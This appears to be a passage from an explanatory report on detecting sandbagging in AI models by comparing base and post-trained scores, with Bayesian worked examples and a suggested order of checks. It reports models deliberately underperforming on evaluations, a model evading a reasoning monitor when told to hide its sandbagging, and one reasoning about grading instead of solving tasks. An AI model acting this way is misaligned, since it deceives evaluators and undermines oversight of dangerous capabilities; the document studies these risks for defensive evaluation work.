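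likelihood ratio = chance of the gap if the model is sandbagging ÷ chance of the gap if it isn't.

If the likelihood ratio is 1, the gap is no evidence either way. Otherwise, the evaluator converts the prior probability to odds, multiplies them by the ratio, and converts the result back to a probability.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator gives a base model and its post-trained version 400 short-answer questions on dangerous topics and 400 harmless ones of similar format and difficulty.

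| Questions | Base model | Post-trained model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 62% | 48% | 14 |
| Harmless | 70% | 69% | 1 |

The gap is 13 points larger on the dangerous questions. If the four sets of answers are independent samples, the standard error of this excess is

√[(0.62 × 0.38 + 0.48 × 0.52 + 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.69 × 0.31) ÷ 400] ≈ 0.048,

or 4.8 points, so the excess is about 2.7 standard errors. The real standard error is probably a little smaller, because both models answer the same questions and tend to find the same ones hard.

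If the true excess were zero, chance would produce one this large about once in 300 comparisons. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but refusals and uneven forgetting are as plausible as before, so the result doesn't show that the model is almost certainly sandbagging. Luck is harder to dismiss if the evaluator ran many tests. In 30 such comparisons, the chance of at least one excess this large is about 9%.

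Suppose the evaluator thinks that 1% of comparable models sandbag on tests like this, and that a gap this large would appear in half of the models that sandbag and a tenth of those that don't. The likelihood ratio is then 50 ÷ 10 = 5. Out of 10,000 models, 100 would be sandbagging and 50 of them would show the gap, along with 990 of the other 9,900. Only 50 of the 1,040 models with the gap would be sandbagging, or about 5%, so sandbagging is still unlikely even though the gap has made it almost five times as probable.

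### If the model refused many questions

Suppose the evaluator now reads the post-trained model's 400 answers to the dangerous questions and finds that 56 are refusals or replies the grading program couldn't parse. The program marked all 56 as incorrect. The score depends heavily on how the evaluator treats them.

| Treatment of the 56 answers | Post-trained score | Gap from the base model's 62% |
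|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 48% | 14 |
| Leave them out | 56% | 6 |
| Credit them at the base model's overall rate, 62% | 57% | 5 |
| Count them as right | 62% | 0 |

Crediting the 56 answers at the base model's overall rate adds about 35 correct answers and leaves a gap of about 5 points, or roughly 1.5 standard errors. After subtracting the 1-point gap on harmless questions, the excess is less than one standard error. This result is about as likely with sandbagging as without it, so the probability of sandbagging falls back to around 1%.

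Crediting the post-trained model for the 56 refused questions at the base model's overall rate is crude, because those questions may be easier or harder than the rest. Using the base model's results on the same 56 questions is better. The refused questions then add the same number of correct answers to both scores, so any remaining gap comes from the 344 questions that the post-trained model answered.

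If the base model got 45 of the 56 right, the gap shrinks to about 3 points. If it got only 20 right, the gap is 9 points, and refusals explain much less of it. Either way, the evaluator assumes that post-training did not remove the model's knowledge of the questions it refused.

Published results differ in how they score refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts them as correct answers to get a cautious upper bound. On a 60-question test of practical knowledge about making biological weapons, this raised Astra's score from 63.33% to 90.00%, a difference of 16 questions, and moved it above OpenAI's warning threshold of 80%. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra for OpenAI, instead left refused questions out of its knowledge scores.

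OpenAI's rule makes sense for a safety decision because it prevents refusals from making the model look less capable than it is. The rule is less useful for explaining a gap. In the invented example, it would remove the whole gap even if the post-trained model had forgotten the answers to all 56 questions.

### If one demonstration restores the score

Suppose instead that the post-trained model refused almost nothing and the program could read its answers. The evaluator trains a copy of the model on one correct worked answer, and the copy's score on the dangerous questions returns to 62%. The sandbagging models in UK AISI's auditing game recovered after this kind of training, but some honest models improved too.

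If the score would recover in 90% of sandbagging models with such a gap and in 40% of other models with one, recovery is 2.25 times as likely under sandbagging. The odds of sandbagging become 1/99 × 5 × 2.25, or about 0.11, a probability of about 10%. If the score had not recovered, the same assumptions would have lowered the probability to just under 1%.

The 40% must apply only to honest models that already do worse on dangerous questions. Many of these score low because of a trained reluctance or an odd answer format, and a demonstration could fix either. If 80% of them would recover, the ratio is only about 1.1, and the probability stays near 5%. An evaluator who multiplied the two ratios without considering this would be too confident.

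### Other priors, other evidence

The table shows how the answer changes with different assumptions. The ratio of 11.25 combines the gap with a successful demonstration.

| Prior | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 11.25 | Ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 4.8% | 10.2% | 16.8% |
| 10% | 18.2% | 35.7% | 55.6% | 69.0% |

The prior matters most, and reasonable people will disagree about it. Testers have found no clear case of unprompted sandbagging in real evaluations, which favours a low prior. But Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as saying he is very worried that Astra is sandbagging on safety-related tasks it dislikes. Someone who shares his worry might start with a prior of 10%, and the gap alone would raise the probability of sandbagging to 36%.

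Researchers also disagree about whether a model would gain anything by sandbagging. Anthropic argued in 2025 that sandbagging on general ability tests would serve few strategic goals for Claude Opus 4, because a model that seems unreliable gets less use and fewer opportunities for sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) counters that a misaligned model might want to hide how capable it is, or mislead researchers about longer-term trends, while it waits for a better opportunity. This makes a motive plausible, but it doesn't show how often models have one.

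Some evidence that sounds decisive, such as a confession, deserves only a modest likelihood ratio. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions about whether they sandbag. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the honest model from which UK AISI made its sandbagging models, gave false confessions on three of 11 questions. For instance, it said its training had taught it to imitate a weaker model on evaluations. Three other ordinary models gave no false confessions, so an evaluator would need to know how readily a particular kind of model confesses.

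A lack of suspicious reasoning from GPT-6 Astra is also only modest evidence against sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on 400 WMDP questions about hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, a monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberately wrong answers, but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

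Those rates are for single answers, and a whole test gives the monitor more chances. Astra's drop in accuracy is about 64 answers in 400. If the monitor caught 10% of them, it would still flag about six. But if it wrongly flagged 2% of the other 336 answers, there would also be about seven false alarms. The evaluator would need to know how many flags an honest model produces before drawing any conclusion.

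### A model can sandbag and still beat its base

As in the earlier example of MiMo-V2.5, gains from post-training can keep a comparison with the base model from revealing sandbagging. If post-training adds *g* points of ability and the model hides *h* points, then

gap = *h* − *g*.

A post-trained model that sandbags scores below its base only if it hides more ability than it gained in post-training. Suppose the base model scores 62% on the dangerous questions, post-training raises its ability to 80%, and the post-trained model deliberately scores 65%. It hides 15 points but still scores 3 points above its base. In OpenAI's test, Astra hid about 16 points when told to. If its base model would have scored below 68.9% on the same questions, an evaluator looking for a gap would have found none.

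Harmless questions can help here too. If the same post-training raised the harmless score from 70% to 85%, the post-trained model would beat its base on both sets, but its gain would be 12 points smaller on the dangerous one. Evaluators should calculate this excess even when the post-trained model doesn't score below its base. The excess will be weaker evidence than in the first example, because developers train hardest on useful subjects and would expect larger gains on them.

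An evaluator who finds no gap should lower the probability of sandbagging only slightly. In the first example, half of sandbagging models and a tenth of the others showed the excess, so 50% of sandbagging models and 90% of the others did not. Finding no excess would therefore lower the probability of sandbagging from 1% to about 0.6%.

But if post-training gains usually mask the hidden ability, perhaps only 10% of sandbagging models and 2% of the others would show an excess. The likelihood ratio for an excess would still be 5, but finding none would lower the probability of sandbagging only to about 0.9%. The absence of an excess can therefore be very weak evidence against sandbagging, even when an excess would be useful evidence for it.

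### An order for the checks

An evaluator who finds a gap should usually start with the cheap checks that could reveal a common cause:

1. Confirm which system produced the answers, including its weights, system prompt, filters and any fallback model. Do this for every run, since Forethought warns that a provider could quickly switch hidden changes on or off, or apply them to only a few users.
2. Read both models' wrong answers, and count refusals, unreadable replies and replies that hit a length limit.
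3. Repeat the comparison on new questions, giving each model several suitable formats. If the evaluator picked this gap because it was the largest of many, it will probably shrink.
4. Compare the gap with the one on matched harmless questions.
5. Test a helpful-only version and the checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from different stages of training.
6. Train a copy of the model on correct examples, and do the same to the base model.
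7. Look for a motive by changing the stakes, reading the model's reasoning and examining its internal activity.

Training comes after the checks for format problems and trained reluctance because a restored score is hard to interpret without those checks. An evaluator who has little time and only needs to know how dangerous the model is could reasonably go straight to training.

### Finding the stage where the fall began

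A developer can find which training stage lowered the score by testing a checkpoint from the end of each stage on the same questions. The results for the model in the invented example might look like this.

| Checkpoint | Dangerous questions | Harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 62% | 70% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 61% | 70% |
| After reinforcement learning | 68% | 73% |
| After safety training | 48% | 69% |

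The score on dangerous questions fell by 20 points, not 14, and it fell during safety training. The evaluator should now consider refusals and less detailed answers the main possible explanations. If the score had fallen during supervised fine-tuning, the evaluator would first check the example answers, which might have come from a weaker model or taught the model a format that the grading program couldn't read. A fall during reinforcement learning might come from the model settling on a few approaches.

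Reinforcement learning could also make a model think more about how testers will grade it. In one experiment, researchers gave a version of OpenAI's o4-mini further training to improve its capabilities. They found no sandbagging in 600 samples of a question-answering test before this training, and 14 cases in 600 samples afterwards. In many of those 14, the model reasoned about the purpose of the evaluation and how to meet its success conditions instead of trying to solve the problem.

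An evaluator can't infer a model's motive from the training stage at which its score fell. Safety training might teach a model to be cautious, but it might also teach it which tests lead to restrictions. A developer could return to the checkpoint from before the fall and repeat the next stage without some of its data. If the score no longer fell without the refusal examples, those examples would be the likely cause. This would be expensive for a large model, but it would test a cause directly, unlike comparing finished checkpoints.

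METR already asks developers about earlier checkpoints. For its 2025 review, it asked Anthropic to confirm that nobody had seen the model sandbag at any point in training, and that no training had silently reduced the abilities relevant to certain safety thresholds. Anthropic answered, but METR couldn't publish the answers. METR interviewed only one employee to check them, and found no substantial inconsistencies.

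### Acting before the motive is known

Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 60% on the dangerous questions. The post-trained model's 48% falls below that threshold, but the base model's 62% meets it. One policy is to treat the higher score as the post-trained model's ability, whatever caused the gap. The developer would then add the safeguards immediately, without having to decide whether the model was sandbagging.

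Developers already do something similar. Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 using the scores of every snapshot it tested. OpenAI tested two versions of Astra on predicting how mutations change a protein and reported the higher score, 0.40 from the main version rather than 0.35 from a helpful-only version. The helpful-only version did slightly better on a test involving coronaviruses, scoring 0.45 against 0.42, so testing only one version would sometimes give the lower result.

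Taking the higher score can overstate what a model can do. If post-training really removed 14 points of ability, the developer would be adding safeguards that the released model doesn't need. The highest of many scores will also be partly luck, so the test that produced it is worth repeating. These drawbacks seem acceptable when the alternative is releasing a dangerous model with too few safeguards, especially if users can download the weights and might recover the ability with further training.

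Even the higher of the two scores may understate what the model can do. OpenAI describes its own evaluations as a lower bound on its models' abilities. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) criticises Anthropic for offering very little evidence of an upper limit on what Claude Opus 4.6 could do autonomously. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five first said this was likely or already possible, then changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thinks tests that could rule out dangerous abilities are still feasible, and recommends developing them.

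This policy also does nothing about a model that is deceiving its developers. Safeguards against misuse protect people from users who want dangerous help. They offer less protection against a model that secretly underperforms when developers use it to write code, conduct safety research or monitor other models. Developers therefore have a reason to investigate why the model scored low even after they settle on a safe estimate of its ability.

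An investigation can be worthwhile even if sandbagging is unlikely. If there is a 5% chance that the model is sandbagging, and an investigation would catch half of such cases, it has a 2.5% chance of finding sandbagging. It is then worth doing if the harm prevented by finding sandbagging would be more than 40 times the cost of the investigation. If the chance of sandbagging is 1%, the harm would have to be more than 200 times the cost.

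A developer can follow both policies by using the higher score immediately and investigating the motive if the excess survives checks for refusals and format problems. In the version of the example with 56 refused or unreadable answers, testing a helpful-only model would probably be enough. If the model refused few questions and its score recovered after one demonstration, a 10% probability of sandbagging would be a good reason to stop using it to monitor other models until the developer had done more tests, but a poor reason to announce that the model had deceived anyone.

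### Who can test the base model?

Anyone with enough computing power can make the comparison for models whose developers publish both versions, as researchers have done with Llama, Gemma and Qwen. For closed models, outsiders depend on the developer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access, which roughly match the checks above:

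| Level | Access to the model | Checks it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Questions and answers, written reasoning, training checkpoints, helpful-only versions | Counting refusals, comparing formats, scoring each stage |
| 2 | Also fine-tuning and the probabilities of output tokens | Training on correct examples, probability scoring |
| 3 | Also full access to internal activity | Probes and other internal methods |

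Their list doesn't mention base models by name, though a developer could include one among the checkpoints. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had yet piloted the third level on a closed model. They also cite a European standard of at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week might be enough to count refusals, but probably not to design matched questions and retrain several checkpoints.

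The standard comes from the European Union's Code of Practice, which AI developers can sign to show that they are meeting their legal duties. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the Code as requiring signatories to give qualified outside evaluators adequate access, for example to a model's internal activity and to the versions with the fewest safety measures. A helpful-only model would fit that last description. A base model might too, since it has had no safety training, but this is unclear from the summary.

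The Code also requires testing methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, according to a companion page, *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's power to enforce the underlying rules, including by requesting access to models, was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

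Developers have occasionally published comparisons with a base model, as OpenAI did for GPT-4's exam results in 2023, but these don't seem to be a regular part of safety reports. In its biological tests of Astra, OpenAI compared the model with a helpful-only version and with GPT-5.6 Sol. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments should have access to models from before safety measures are applied, though these needn't be raw base models.

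Bowen and colleagues also found that companies offering downloadable models reported the least. Meta said only that it had detected no meaningful increase in what malicious users could do with Llama 3.1 405B, and DeepSeek published no safety evaluation of R1. Outsiders can at least run their own tests on these models.

No published study appears to have validated a gap between base and post-trained scores as a detector of sandbagging. Cacioli noted in April 2026 that most research has focused on recovering hidden abilities rather than detecting underperformance from a model's answers. Taylor and colleagues tested detection in a game whose rules excluded comparing base and post-trained scores.

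A proper validation would start with several base models and give each one realistic post-training, with and without sandbagging. Researchers who didn't know which models were sandbagging would measure the gaps, then count how often a large gap correctly indicated sandbagging. They would need many models to get a precise estimate. If 10 of 20 sandbagging models and 2 of 20 non-sandbagging models showed a large gap, the estimated likelihood ratio would be 5, but its 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.25 to 20. With a prior of 1%, the probability of sandbagging given a large gap could then be from about 1% to 17%.
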